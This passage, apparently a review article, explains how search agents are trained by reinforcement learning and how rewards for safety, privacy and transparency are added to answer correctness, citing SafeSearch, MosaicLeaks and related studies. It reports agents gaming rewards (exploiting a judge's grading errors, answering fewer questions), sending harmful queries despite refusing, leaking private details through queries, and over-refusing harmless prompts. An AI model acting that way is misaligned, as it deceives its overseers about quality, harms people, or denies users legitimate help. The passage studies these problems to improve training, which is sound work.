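# Reward design for search agents: adding fairness, transparency and safety to answer correctness

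## How search agents are trained and what their reward measures

A search agent is a language model that answers questions using a search engine. It decides whether to search and what to search for, reads the results, and searches again until it decides it has read enough to answer. Earlier retrieval-augmented generation systems usually fetched documents once, using the user's question as the query, and answered from the results. People use search agents for factual questions, literature reviews and the long reports called "deep research".

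Developers increasingly train search agents by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many questions, a program scores each attempt, and an update makes the better-scoring behaviour more likely. The score is the reward, and in most published systems it depends chiefly on whether the final answer is correct. But an agent can reach a correct answer by searching for dangerous material, by reasoning that has little to do with the pages it retrieved, or by habitually picking one website over others just as good. Researchers who design rewards for safety, transparency and fairness try to make the score reflect these problems too. They have trained search agents with rewards for safety and for transparency, but have mostly just measured fairness in search agents or optimised it in other kinds of system.

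### One question from start to finish

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a design that much later work builds on or uses for comparison. One example question asks for the city and state where the singer behind a women's fragrance called Curious was born. The agent first writes out what it needs to find, then searches for "Curious fragrance information" and retrieves a passage that names Britney Spears. It searches for her birthplace, and the next passage gives McComb, Mississippi. Although it already has the answer, it runs a third search, on the location of McComb, before answering "McComb, Mississippi". A model trained in the same way but without a search engine named Beyoncé as the singer and answered "Houston".

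The prompt tells the model to put its reasoning, queries and answer inside separate pairs of tags. When the model closes a search tag, generation pauses. A program extracts the query and sends it to a retriever, which returns three passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. The program adds the passages to the text, and the model continues writing. If the model produces neither a query nor an answer, the program inserts a statement that the action was incorrect and an instruction to rethink. The run ends when the model answers or has used four actions. The complete text, with reasoning, queries, passages and answer in order, is called a trajectory, or rollout.

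### From a reward to an update

At every point in a trajectory, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). This rule for assigning probabilities is called the policy, and training adjusts it. The program samples tokens at random from the policy, so repeated attempts at one question differ. Some will look up the perfume, and others will guess. Training then raises the probability of the tokens in the more successful attempts, without using examples of good searches.

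Search-R1 uses exact match (EM) as its reward. An answer scores 1 if it equals the reference answer, ignoring details such as capitals and punctuation, and 0 otherwise. If the reference is "McComb, Mississippi", both "Houston" and "McComb" get 0. Many other systems use the F1 score, which gives partial credit for overlapping words. "McComb" contains no wrong word (precision 1) but only half the words of the reference (recall 1/2), so its F1 score is 2/3.

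The full training objective has a second part:

maximise  E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π_θ ‖ π_ref )

Here x is a question, y a trajectory, r the reward, π_θ the policy being trained and π_ref a frozen reference model, usually the model as it was at the start of training. The KL divergence measures how far apart the two policies are. It is zero when they assign the same probabilities, and it grows as the trained policy favours text that the reference model would rarely produce. Subtracting it keeps the policy close to the reference model, so that training does not degrade its language ability or lead it to produce strange text that happens to score well. The weight β sets the strength of this penalty. Search-R1 uses 0.001, which lets the policy move quite far from the reference model.

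Unlike in ordinary language-model training, a large part of each search agent's trajectory is text the model did not write. If the update covered the retrieved passages, it would raise or lower the probability of Wikipedia sentences according to whether the final answer was right, which teaches the model nothing about searching. Search-R1 therefore masks retrieved tokens, so that the update covers only what the model generated. When Jin and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without the mask, average exact match over seven question-answering benchmarks was 0.431 with it and 0.343 without.

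Masking also limits what any reward can change. A retrieved page may be false, harmful or one-sided, but training can change only the query that fetched it and what the model writes afterwards.

A reward of 1 is good news on a hard question and no news on an easy one, so the update works with the advantage, which expresses how much better a trajectory scored than expected. GRPO, the algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, takes its expectation from other attempts at the same question. The program samples a group of trajectories, scores them all, and computes for each trajectory i

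A_i = (R_i − mean(R)) / std(R)

where R_i is the reward of that trajectory and the mean and standard deviation run over the group. Suppose four attempts at the perfume question earn 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.5 and every reward lies 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.5 and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. (Some implementations use the sample standard deviation, which divides by three instead of four and gives about ±0.87.) The update then makes every token that the model wrote in the first two trajectories more likely and every token it wrote in the other two less likely, within a limit on how far one update may move the probabilities.

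This gives every step in a run the same credit, regardless of how much it helped. The unnecessary third search in a successful run gets the same +1 as the query that found the singer, and an excellent first query in a failed run gets −1. If all four attempts succeed or all four fail, every reward equals the mean, so the group provides no signal about the answers.

The formula also affects how a value term works, meaning any part of the reward that scores safety, transparency or fairness. If the second correct trajectory contains a query that a safety grader rejects, and the designer deducts 0.5 for it, the rewards become 1, 0.5, 0 and 0, and the advantages are roughly +1.51, +0.30, −0.90 and −0.90. The trajectory with the rejected query still has a positive advantage because two others in the group scored lower, so training still encourages it, though less than before. In this group, the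 deduction would have to exceed two thirds for training to discourage the trajectory.

PPO, the older algorithm, trains a second model, called a value function, to predict the reward still to come at each token, and derives the advantage from the gap between prediction and result. GRPO averages over a group of attempts instead, which saves the memory and computation of a second model that is typically about as large as the policy. It is unclear which suits search agents better. With a 7-billion-parameter base model, Jin and colleagues got 0.431 from PPO and 0.350 from GRPO, whose reward collapsed in long runs. In *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) also found GRPO the least stable, but with their prompt its final score was slightly higher than PPO's, at 0.433 against 0.422.

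### Scoring the answer and scoring the steps

Exact match and F1 are outcome rewards, which depend only on the final answer. They are easy to compute and need no annotation beyond a reference answer, but they leave much of an agent's behaviour unsupervised, and agents learn to exploit this during training. Xu and colleagues traced the collapse of their F1-trained agents to the reward, which gives 0 for both a wrong answer and no answer. The agents answered fewer and fewer questions, while their accuracy on those they did answer stayed roughly the same. Deducting 0.1 for a missing answer and another 0.1 for running no search fixed this, and raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average exact match from 0.391 to 0.429.

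Agents can also search too much, as Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) show in *SAAS*. Under a correctness reward, runs without any search had almost vanished by training step 50, and the share of searches made after the agent already had enough evidence rose towards half. A program can count searches exactly, but a fixed penalty for each one made matters worse. The agent stopped making searches it needed, accuracy fell below that of the agent trained without the penalty, and training collapsed around step 250. A penalty that applied only to fully correct runs and depended on the question worked better. If the model can answer from memory, every search is penalized; if it needs to search, only searches beyond the number used in the shortest correct run, measured by searches, are penalized. Their 7-billion-parameter agent reached 48.7% accuracy with 0.97 searches per question, against 42.9%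 and 1.25 for Search-R1.

A process reward scores an intermediate step, such as one query. In *DeepSeekMath*'s version, each token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores of the steps that end at or after it, so a mistake counts against its own step and earlier ones, but not later ones. Whether process rewards help search agents seems to depend on the details. In *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents*, Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025) gave the agent a bonus of 0.1 when it answered wrongly but had retrieved a passage containing the right answer. With PPO, average exact match for a 3-billion-parameter model dropped from 0.389 to 0.340, and in the other configurations the bonus had little effect or did slight harm. They concluded that the outcome reward already teaches the agent to write good queries.

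Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, got a better result with a finer-grained reward. They built training questions with a record of every passage needed to answer them, and rewarded each search for the new evidence it found. Adding this bonus to the reward for the whole trajectory raised average F1 from 51.25 to 52.64, while applying it only to the tokens of the query that found the evidence raised it to 54.34. The two studies used different models and outcome rewards, so their results do not directly contradict each other. But the second study's comparison was controlled, and it means that designers have to decide where in the trajectory to apply a score as well as what it should measure.

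String matching suits short factual answers, but even there it rejects valid rephrasings. He, Yang and colleagues (2025) therefore trained their agent in *WebSeer* on F1 but evaluated it with an LLM judge, a language model prompted to grade another model's output. Questions like "is this query harmful?" or "does this passage support that claim?" usually have no string to match, so a designer needs either a judge or a reward model, which is trained to predict such grades and takes less compute to run many thousands of times.

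In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) avoided learned graders for mathematics, coding and logic because they had led to reward hacking in large-scale training, where the policy raised its score without doing what the score was meant to measure. It used rule-based rewards for those tasks. It had no such rule for harmlessness, so it trained a safety reward model on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled "safe" or "unsafe", and used it to grade the reasoning as well as the final reply. It limited preference-based rewards to the last 400 of 1,700 training steps in that stage, having found that longer use may lead to reward hacking. DeepSeek-R1 is a general reasoning model, not a search agent, but search agents face the same problem because most rewards for values such as fairness, transparency and safety need a learned grader, while correctness rewards can do without one.

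### What designers have added so far

*A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tabulates 61 systems and frameworks and lists reward terms for 56 of them. By far the most common addition to answer correctness is a format reward, which 32 of the 56 give the agent for using its tags and tool calls properly. In the empirical study by Jin and colleagues, a format reward raised the score of a 3-billion-parameter base model trained with PPO from 0.303 to 0.389. Instruction-tuned models gained less and sometimes scored lower.

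About 16 of the systems include a reward term for search effort or resource use. Most of these discourage searching, but Pangu DeepDiver and ReZero reward additional or repeated searches, on the view that agents give up too early. Several other systems score the quality of the evidence, for instance by how much information each retrieval adds.

None of the listed rewards includes a term for safety or fairness. Only VERITAS comes close to rewarding transparency, with a term for faithfulness, the degree to which reasoning or an answer rests on the available evidence. The "diversity reward" in O²-Searcher encourages varied queries so that the agent does not repeat itself, and does not measure whether the agent treats its sources fairly. The table reflects ordinary practice as of October 2025, and several of the experiments in later sections are newer or outside its scope.

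Lin and colleagues acknowledge this gap and list "value-aligned reward design" among their directions for future work, by which they mean that "optimization objectives incorporate fairness, transparency, and safety constraints". They give no formula, and all three terms need precise definitions before anyone can compute them.

A search agent is safe if it neither looks for nor passes on material that would help someone do harm. The definition has to cover search queries as well as answers, because an agent can retrieve dangerous instructions and then decline to repeat them. The usual measure is the harmful rate, the share of responses to harmful test prompts that a judge labels unsafe. Agents trained only for correctness tend to lose some of the safety behaviour they started with.

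Transparency means that a reader can trace the answer to its basis. The reasoning draws on what the agent retrieved, the citations support the claims they accompany, and the agent reports when the evidence is weak. A long, readable chain of reasoning does not meet this standard if the agent did not use it to reach the answer.

Fairness means that equally suitable sources have a comparable chance of being selected. An unfair agent shows source preference, which means it tends to pick items from one site over equally suitable items from another. Over time, this leads to unequal exposure, where exposure is the share of attention or selections that each source receives. Fairness can also mean other things, such as serving different groups of users equally, but this definition concerns a choice that search agents in particular make for their users.

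### Where a value term can attach

A safety term fits naturally on the query, which is the earliest place to apply one. The model writes the query, so the mask does not cover it, and a grader can read it before any search runs. The results of Huang and colleagues suggest attaching the safety score to the query's own tokens as well as to the total reward.

The agent next chooses among the results, though some designs leave it little choice. Search-R1 automatically inserts the top three passages, so the agent can only choose which of them to rely on. The agent of He and colleagues receives a page of Google results with titles, addresses and snippets, and uses a separate tool to open the ones it picks. Because opening a page is an action with its own tokens, a reward can apply to it directly. Source preference is easiest to observe in agents like this.

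Transparency terms fit naturally on the reasoning between searches, which shows what the agent claims to have concluded from each passage. The judge needs the passages as well as the reasoning to grade it, which takes more time and compute than grading a query. The final answer is the simplest place to apply reward terms because every finished trajectory has one, and a grader can check it for harmful content, sound citations and honest expression of uncertainty. But a score on the answer alone has the same weakness as exact match, because GRPO spreads it evenly over every token that led to the answer, whether the step was good or bad.

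Fairness often fits none of these places, because a single trajectory seldom reveals it. An agent that opens one encyclopedia and ignores another of equal quality has done nothing wrong by doing so once. The preference becomes visible only across many runs, so the fairness term has to apply to a batch of trajectories. R1-Searcher++ offers a modest precedent. As Lin and colleagues describe it, it compares the number of searches across several responses and favours the correct one that used the fewest. That comparison stays within one question, though, while a source's exposure adds up over thousands of questions. A designer who measures an imbalance over a batch still has to decide how much of it to assign to each trajectory.

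## Rewarding safe queries and safe answers

Giving a language model a search engine often makes it more likely to give harmful answers to dangerous requests. *SafeSearch* (Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues, 2025) measured this with Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful instructions. Without search, the model gave harmful answers to 14.3% of them. The rate was 51.0% when a program searched for the user's exact words every time and gave the model the results. A search agent built on the same model gave harmful answers to 27.3% of the instructions, and to 36.3% after training with a correctness reward, as in Search-R1.

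That training also raised the agent's exact match on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, from 45.5% to 54.9%, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have seen nothing wrong. The size of the problem varies between models. Mistral-NeMo-Minitron-8B went from 1.9% on its own to 11.2% as an untrained agent, while Qwen-2.5-14B showed no rise (8.8% on its own and 7.9% as an agent). With limited resources, Zhan and colleagues trained only the 3-billion and 7-billion models for correctness, so the 14B figures don't show how such training would affect a larger model.

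Zhan and colleagues suggest that an agent may start searching for a harmless purpose and then repeat harmful material from its sources. Asked how to kidnap someone in New York, it might look up recent kidnapping cases to explain the legal consequences, and then summarise results that describe how the crimes were done. To see how much the queries matter, they had a judge label each query safe or unsafe, then grouped the runs by whether the agent had made no queries, only safe ones or at least one unsafe one. On StrongREJECT and on RRB, a set of 919 harmful prompts, answers were least often harmful when the agent had not searched and most often harmful when it had made an unsafe query. Across all agents, the correlation between searching, especially unsafely, and harmful output was 0.75. This does not prove that the queries caused the harm, because a model inclined to comply with harmful requests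 will probably write both unsafe queries and unsafe answers.

*RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) got closer to the cause by controlling which documents the models received. It tested five models on the same harmful questions with no documents, with a Wikipedia article containing the answer, with articles on the topic that lacked the answer, and with unrelated articles. All five gave harmful responses most often when the article contained the answer and least often with unrelated articles, so a longer prompt is not enough to weaken a model's safety training. With on-topic articles that lacked the answer, three models responded harmfully at about the same rate as without documents or less, and a fourth did so slightly more. Qwen-2.5-7B was the exception. It refused one question about dispersing a chemical agent when given no documents, but when given on-topic articles, it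 stated that they did not explain how and then supplied the steps from memory. Most of the SafeSearch results come from this model, so they may overstate how much harmless search results weaken the safety of other models.

### Building the reward

Zhan and colleagues trained on two kinds of prompt, shuffled together. There were 79,168 ordinary questions with reference answers and 12,204 prompts from the training set of WildTeaming, a collection of harmful requests disguised with tricks such as role-play. They mixed the two because earlier work had found that training for safety after training for usefulness can cost accuracy. An ordinary question earns 1 for an exact match and loses 0.1 for badly formatted output. A harmful prompt earns

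R = λ_s · [ s + λ_q · Σ_t η^(t−1) · v(q_t) ]

Here s is the score for the final answer. It is −1.5 if an LLM judge labels the answer unsafe, and otherwise it is the answer's helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 4. The sum runs over the agent's queries, up to three, and v(q_t) is +1 if the judge labels query t safe and −3.5 if not. The discount η is 0.9, so the second query has 90% of the first query's weight and the third has 81%. With PPO, the safety scale λ_s is 0.5 and the query weight λ_q is 0.01. A badly formatted answer gets no credit for being safe and loses a further 0.1 before scaling.

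The helpfulness scale comes from OpenAI's work on GPT-5. A bare refusal or an irrelevant answer gets 1, an answer that only teaches the user something about safety gets 2, one that offers a partial answer or a useful alternative gets 3, and a full and detailed answer gets 4. In one example from the SafeSearch paper, a user asks for help writing a phishing email. The agent searches for how to identify such emails and gives the user a list of warning signs, which the judge rates safe with a helpfulness of 2. With one safe query, that run earns 0.5 × (2 + 0.01), or about 1.01.

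Other combinations show what the agent gains and loses:

- Two safe queries and a safe answer of helpfulness 3 earn 0.5 × (3 + 0.01 × 1.9) = 1.51.
- A bare refusal without a search earns 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.
- One unsafe query followed by an unsafe answer earns 0.5 × (−1.5 − 0.035) = −0.77.
- One unsafe query followed by a safe answer of helpfulness 3 earns 0.5 × (3 − 0.035) = 1.48.

In the last case, an agent that searches for something dangerous but then writes a good, harmless answer receives almost as much reward as one that searches safely throughout, and nearly three times as much as one that refuses.

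The program attaches each query's score to the token that closes the query. With PPO, that score affects the query and the reasoning before it, but not the answer written afterwards.

### What the reward achieved

The table gives results from Zhan and colleagues for the 7B agent trained with PPO. The rows below the full reward give results with one or both of its two distinctive parts removed. Without the helpfulness scale, every safe answer scored 4, including a bare refusal.

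| Reward used in training | Harmful rate, RRB | Harmful rate, StrongREJECT | Harmful rate, WildTeaming | Helpfulness of safe answers, RRB | Runs with a search, RRB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 32.4% | 36.3% | 87.3% | 2.55 | 72.8% |
| Full SafeSearch reward | 2.2% | 0.2% | 1.9% | 2.69 | 21.8% |
| Without query scores | 8.9% | 5.8% | 3.6% | 2.42 | 41.9% |
| Without helpfulness | 2.6% | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.81 | 31.9% |
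| Without either | 3.0% | 0.2% | 0.3% | 1.84 | 15.3% |

SafeSearch was as accurate as the correctness-only agent on TriviaQA (both scored 54.9%) and slightly more accurate on HotpotQA (39.8% against 38.3%), whose questions require combining several articles. Training with GRPO gave similar results, with harmful rates of 1.0% or less on all three sets, but it was less stable and needed a stronger KL penalty.

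The agent trained without query scores or helpfulness in its reward mostly refused, and on StrongREJECT it searched in only 1.4% of runs. Judged by harmful rate alone, it would look as good as the agent trained with the full reward. Zhan and colleagues' stated goal is average helpfulness over all answers, with unsafe answers counted as zero. Multiplying the share of safe answers by their mean helpfulness gives about 2.63 on RRB for the full reward, 1.78 for the reward without either part, and 1.72 for the correctness-only reward. By this measure, the agent that mostly refused was hardly better than the unsafe agent trained only for correctness.

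The 3B model did much less well. Its harmful rate fell from 51.4% to 14.3% on RRB and from 63.5% to 15.0% on StrongREJECT, but was still 48.9% on WildTeaming's disguised prompts, against 88.6% for the correctness-only agent. WildTeaming was the test set closest to the training data, since the safety prompts used in training came from the same collection. The conference version (Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues, 2026), also titled *SafeSearch*, reports an overall reduction in harm of over 70% in its abstract. In the latest tables, the reduction is over 90% on each test set for the 7B model and ranges from 45% to 76% for the 3B model.

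The same model, GPT-OSS-20B, graded answers in training and in these tests, so the agent may have learned to exploit the model's grading errors as well as to behave more safely. Zhan and colleagues therefore regraded the 7B agents with Claude Sonnet 4. SafeSearch's harmful rates rose to 7.2% on RRB, 5.9% on StrongREJECT and 15.7% on WildTeaming. These rates are several times the original figures, but still far below the correctness-only agent's 34.5%, 40.6% and 91.5% when graded by Claude.

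### Why such a small query score can matter

The query scores are much smaller than the answer score. Three safe queries add about 0.014 to the reward and three unsafe ones subtract about 0.047, while one point of helpfulness is worth 0.5. Even so, removing the query scores quadrupled the harmful rate on RRB.

Part of the explanation may be that the query scores break ties. Helpfulness takes only four values, so many attempts at a prompt will end with the same answer score. Suppose four attempts end in a safe answer of helpfulness 3, two after a safe query and two after an unsafe one. The rewards are 1.505, 1.505, 1.4825 and 1.4825. If GRPO normalises these totals in the usual way, the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1, the same as if two attempts had been right and two wrong. Without the query scores, the four rewards would be equal and the group would provide no training signal.

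Zhan and colleagues, however, ran their ablations with PPO, which does not magnify small differences within a group in this way. There the score probably works because it is consistent and comes early. An unsafe query always lowers the reward, even if the answer turns out well. An agent that learns to search for safer things also reads safer pages, and is then more likely to earn the much larger reward for its answer. This explanation is a conjecture, but the effect does not seem to depend on one particular query weight. Every positive weight the researchers tried gave less harm and more helpfulness than zero, though larger weights made accuracy on ordinary questions less stable.

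### Searching less or answering better

The SafeSearch agent also searches much less when it receives a harmful request. On StrongREJECT, the share of runs with a search fell from 68.6% to 4.9%. If searching made the agent unsafe, it might have become safe just by searching less.

The original model without search gives a rough idea of how much avoiding search could achieve. Its harmful rate on StrongREJECT was 14.3%, so returning to that rate would account for about 60% of the fall from 36.3% to 0.2%. The share is a little over half on RRB but only about 7% on WildTeaming, where the original model already complied with 81.7% of the disguised prompts without search. The comparison is approximate because the original model had a different prompt and none of the training. Still, it suggests that avoiding search explains a good part of the improvement on plain requests and very little of it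 on disguised ones, where the agent must have learned to answer differently.

Adding the query scores reduces searching on RRB from 41.9% of runs to 21.8% when the reward includes helpfulness, but raises it from 15.3% to 31.9% when it doesn't. A plausible explanation is that the helpfulness reward already encourages searching, so the penalty for unsafe queries makes the agent more careful, while an agent rewarded only for safety has no reason to search until safe queries receive a bonus. The penalty for an unsafe query is 3.5 times the bonus for a safe one, so the query score by itself favours searching only if the judge is at least 78% likely to accept the query.

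A developer could instead leave the agent unchanged and block dangerous queries or remove dangerous documents. Zhan and colleagues tried both on the correctness-only 7B agent. Blocking queries lowered the harmful rate on StrongREJECT from 36.3% to 31.1%, and filtering documents lowered it to 35.2%. *COMPASS* (Shen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used a larger model as the filter and an untrained agent. Blocking queries had more effect there, lowering harm on WildTeaming from 86.8% to 70.2%, but the filters made the system up to 11.6 times slower on RRB. Neither filter prevents the model from using harmful knowledge it already has, and both can miss a harmful request that the agent has split into innocent-looking searches.

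SafeSearch's query score also has this last weakness. Its judge receives only the text of one query, without the user's request or the earlier queries. Shen and colleagues found that agents sometimes gave harmful answers even when every query in the run was safe.

### The cost of refusing too much

An agent can score perfectly on harmful prompts by refusing everything that sounds dangerous. This over-refusal makes the agent useless to a nurse asking about overdoses or a novelist asking about poisons.

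Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, argue that training a model to choose between complying and refusing is also bad for safety. They asked OpenAI's o3 for the electrical details needed to set off a pyrotechnic charge. Worded as a technical problem, the request got a full answer. Worded more suspiciously, it got a refusal, although both versions asked for the same information. They propose grading what the model writes instead of what the user seems to intend, with the reward

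r = h · s

where h is helpfulness and s is safety, both between 0 and 1. A dangerous answer earns nothing however useful it is, and a minor violation loses only part of the reward. A refusal can score well if it explains itself and offers a good alternative. In a controlled comparison, this training made answers safer when a request had both legitimate and harmful uses, and left safety about the same on openly malicious ones. OpenAI used the method in GPT-5.

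SafeSearch borrows the idea but replaces the product with a fixed penalty for unsafe answers. That penalty determines how much risk is worth taking. Leaving the queries aside, a bare refusal earns 0.5, a safe answer of helpfulness 3 earns 1.5 and an unsafe answer earns −0.75. If the agent thinks the judge will reject its answer with probability p, trying to help pays better than refusing when

1.5(1 − p) − 0.75p > 0.5

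which holds for any p below about 44%. To make refusal the better choice whenever the risk exceeds 10%, the designer would have to lower the unsafe score from −1.5 to −17. The trained 7B agent's harmful rate is nowhere near 44%, presumably because it found many answers that were both safe and useful. Still, the reward contains no rule that the agent should refuse when in doubt.

Zhan and colleagues tested for over-refusal with 300 prompts from OR-Bench, which contains requests that sound dangerous but are mostly harmless. The correctness-only agent refused 1.0% of them, the SafeSearch agent 12.1%, and the version without the helpfulness scale 27.3%. Scoring helpfulness therefore cut over-refusal by more than half but did not eliminate it. Some of the refusals were debatable. When the agent was asked which harmless chemicals would imitate a dangerous reaction for a video, it declined to name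 any but offered safe ways to get an impressive effect, and the benchmark counted this as a refusal.

Another remedy is to reward compliance separately on borderline prompts. In *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026), a model that can look up safety rules gets up to 0.5 for a safe response to a sensitive prompt and another 1.0 for answering instead of refusing. For clearly harmful prompts, it gets up to 1.5 for safety and nothing for compliance. This method requires the designer to sort the prompts beforehand, while SafeSearch's helpfulness scale does not. *RUBAS* (2026), which covers tool-using agents in general, divides the reward further. It uses a rubric, a list of separate checks such as tool use, response safety and helpfulness, and combines the results into one score.

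Search adds a problem that none of these rewards addresses directly. In *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025) found that harmful text in retrieved documents can make a model refuse an innocent question. The same search result can therefore cause a dangerous answer to one user and a needless refusal to another.

### How well the results hold up elsewhere

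Shen and colleagues retrained SafeSearch as a comparison for their own method, using the same number of safety prompts and a different judge, GPT-4o-mini. On Qwen-2.5-7B, the harmful rate was 18.7% on RRB, 17.9% on StrongREJECT and 23.4% on WildTeaming, compared with 44.4%, 41.9% and 87.0% for a correctness-only agent. The reward clearly worked, but much less well than in the original experiments. A stricter judge could explain part of the gap, and the rest may come from differences in training, since researchers seldom tune a rival method as carefully as their own.

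The result for Llama-3.1-8B is more worrying. SafeSearch training raised its agent's rate of harmful answers on StrongREJECT from 10.2% to 19.8%, though it lowered the rate on WildTeaming from 55.2% to 35.9%. Llama started out much safer than Qwen on plain requests, so the correctness training that makes up most of the SafeSearch data could reduce its safety more. A reward tuned on one model may therefore not suit another.

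Shen and colleagues' own method, COMPASS, corrects individual steps. It explores many ways an agent might be led towards a harmful answer, finds the first step that a judge considers risky, and has the model write a safer version. Direct preference optimisation then trains the model to prefer the safer step to the risky one. It learns from these pairs without computing a reward for each new attempt. The corrected steps include the agent's notes on what it has read, which SafeSearch does not score. On Qwen, the average harmful rate was 18.0%, only slightly below the 20.0% they measured for SafeSearch, but on Llama it was 14.6% against 24.8%. COMPASS also took about 22 hours of GPU time instead of 175.

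Both groups trained only models of at most 8 billion parameters for safety, and both let the agents search only a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. Wikipedia does contain harmful information, and Indira Saravanan and Fraser drew 987 dangerous questions from it, each with its answer in an article. But the live web has far more explicit instructions, as well as pages written to manipulate the agents that read them. Larger models may resist both better, as the 14B results hint, or may be more capable of carrying out a harmful request, and these experiments don't show which.

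### Keeping private information out of queries

A query can also do harm by revealing private information. A company's agent may read internal documents and then search the web, and whoever runs the search service sees every query. *MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem with 1,001 research tasks, most of which require an agent to combine invented company documents with web pages. In one example, the agent first searches for a supermarket's online traffic growth in 2020 and later for something involving the figure 15%. Neither query reveals much by itself, but together they suggest that the supermarket's online traffic grew by 15%.

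To measure leakage, a second model guesses private facts from the web queries alone. A run counts as leaking if any guess is at least partly right. An untrained Qwen3-4B-Instruct agent leaked in 34.0% of runs. Rewarding it only for finding the right documents raised the share of tasks it fully solved from 48.7% to 59.3%, but also raised leakage to 51.8%, partly because it made more searches.

Gurung and colleagues then added a privacy penalty for each batch of queries. A small classifier estimates the probability P that a set of queries leaks something. For a new batch w, with W the recent queries including w, the two possible costs are

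c_direct = max(0, P(w) − 0.5)

c_mosaic = max(0, P(W) − max(P(W without w), 0.5))

and the agent loses whichever is larger. Suppose the new batch looks harmless alone (P = 0.3) and the earlier queries did too (P = 0.4), but together they give P = 0.9. The direct cost is 0 and the mosaic cost is 0.4, so the agent loses 0.4. If the earlier queries had already reached 0.85, it would lose only 0.05, because the new batch added little.

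As in SafeSearch, the penalty is too small to override success at the task. Finding the right document earns 1.25 and the penalty cannot exceed 0.5, so a leaky query that finds it still earns more than a discreet one that fails, which earns at most 0.25. The agent therefore learns to choose the more discreet of two queries that would both work. Leakage fell to 6.5% while the agent still solved 58.1% of the tasks. Leakage was 15.1% with only the direct penalty and 14.5% with only a penalty for what batches reveal in combination, so the agent needed both signals. When Claude Opus 4.7, which had no part in the training, judged a sample of 100 tasks, leakage was higher overall but followed the same pattern. It was 52.0% for the untrained agent, 75.7% after task training and 14.3% with the penalty.

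After training, this agent made more web queries per task (5.1, up from 3.8) but named the company in a smaller share of them (16.8%, down from 42.9%). The drop did not come from searching less, which makes the result easier to interpret than SafeSearch's, where the effects of less searching and better answers are hard to separate. It also shows how a query score can account for earlier queries, which SafeSearch's judge cannot do. The evidence is limited, though. The documents describe only three companies, the observer sees every query in order, and when the classifier flags a set of queries as leaking, it is right only 62.5% of the time.

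*Need to Know* (2026) takes a simpler approach and trains a separate model to rewrite the user's request before it leaves the trusted system. The reward favours rewrites that keep what the task needs and remove other sensitive details. Since one leaked phrase spoils the whole rewrite, every token gets the same advantage. This suits a single request, but scoring each rewrite separately would miss what several reveal together.

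Developers can also combine training with a filter. When Gurung and colleagues removed every named person, place and organisation from the trained agent's queries, leakage fell to 1.1%, but the agent solved only 52.6% of the tasks.

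## Penalising harmful queries through the model's internal representations

SafeSearch trains on thousands of harmful prompts and uses an LLM judge to read every query during training. In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025) propose a penalty that requires neither. They compute the penalty from the model's internal state just before it writes a query, and they train the model only on ordinary questions.

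### Agents that refuse but still search

Yang and colleagues trained three Qwen-2.5 models (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters) and a 3-billion-parameter Llama-3.2 model to answer questions by searching, with a reward based mainly on correctness. They trained each model once with every combination of algorithm (PPO or GRPO) and search source (a copy of Wikipedia or live Google results), for a total of 16 runs. All the models had already gone through instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones.

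The researchers then gave the agents harmful requests from four public benchmarks. An LLM judge scored how firmly each agent refused, how safe its whole response was and how safe each query was, on a scale from 0 to 100 where higher is safer. By this measure, search training did not weaken refusals. The 7B Qwen agent scored 92.5 for refusal, and the model it started from scored 91.8.

Query safety dropped when the researchers led the agent to search before it could refuse. The table shows the conditions with the largest relative drops.

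| Agent | Condition | Refusal | Response safety | Query safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, Wikipedia | Normal | 92.5 | 89.5 | 72.3 |
| Qwen 7B, Wikipedia | Early search | 71.8 | 65.4 | 22.7 |
| Llama 3B, web | Normal | 97.2 | 96.2 | 37.5 |
| Llama 3B, web | Early search | 75.5 | 75.0 | 11.4 |

Query safety drops by 68.6% for Qwen and 69.6% for Llama. The paper's abstract presents the Qwen figure as a drop relative to the starting model, but it matches the drop within the trained agent when it has to search early. The starting models also do badly when they have to search early, with query scores of 37.0 and 22.5. The trained agents' scores in the table are 14 and 11 points lower, so search training explains only part of the problem, though its effect appeared in both model families and with both algorithms.

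Refusing did not stop the agents from sending harmful queries, so a developer who checked only for refusals would have missed most of the problem. When the researchers had the Qwen agent state a refusal and then search, its refusal score stayed at 92.5 but its queries scored only 46.0. Even in normal use, the 14B agent had a refusal score of 94.5 but a query score of 22.8.

Yang and colleagues blame the correctness reward. A query that closely repeats the question often finds the answer, so training favours such queries. A harmful request then produces a harmful query. Instruction tuning had taught the models to search for safer information, such as the legal consequences of money laundering, but they usually did so after they had begun to refuse, a step that an early search skips. The similarity in meaning between request and query, on a scale where 1 means identical, rose from 0.62 to 0.86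 for Qwen and from 0.79 to 0.91 for Llama.

GRPO made queries less safe than PPO did, perhaps because it gives every token in a successful run the same credit, including the tokens of a query that just copies the question. Over 200 steps of GRPO training, accuracy rose while query safety fell. This fits the explanation, but rewarding agents for rephrasing questions and checking whether their queries stayed safer would test it more directly.

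### Finding a harmful-query direction

As a language model reads a text, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. This list is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. If hidden states before harmful queries differ consistently from those before harmless ones, the difference gives a direction in that space:

d = mean(h_harmful) − mean(h_harmless)

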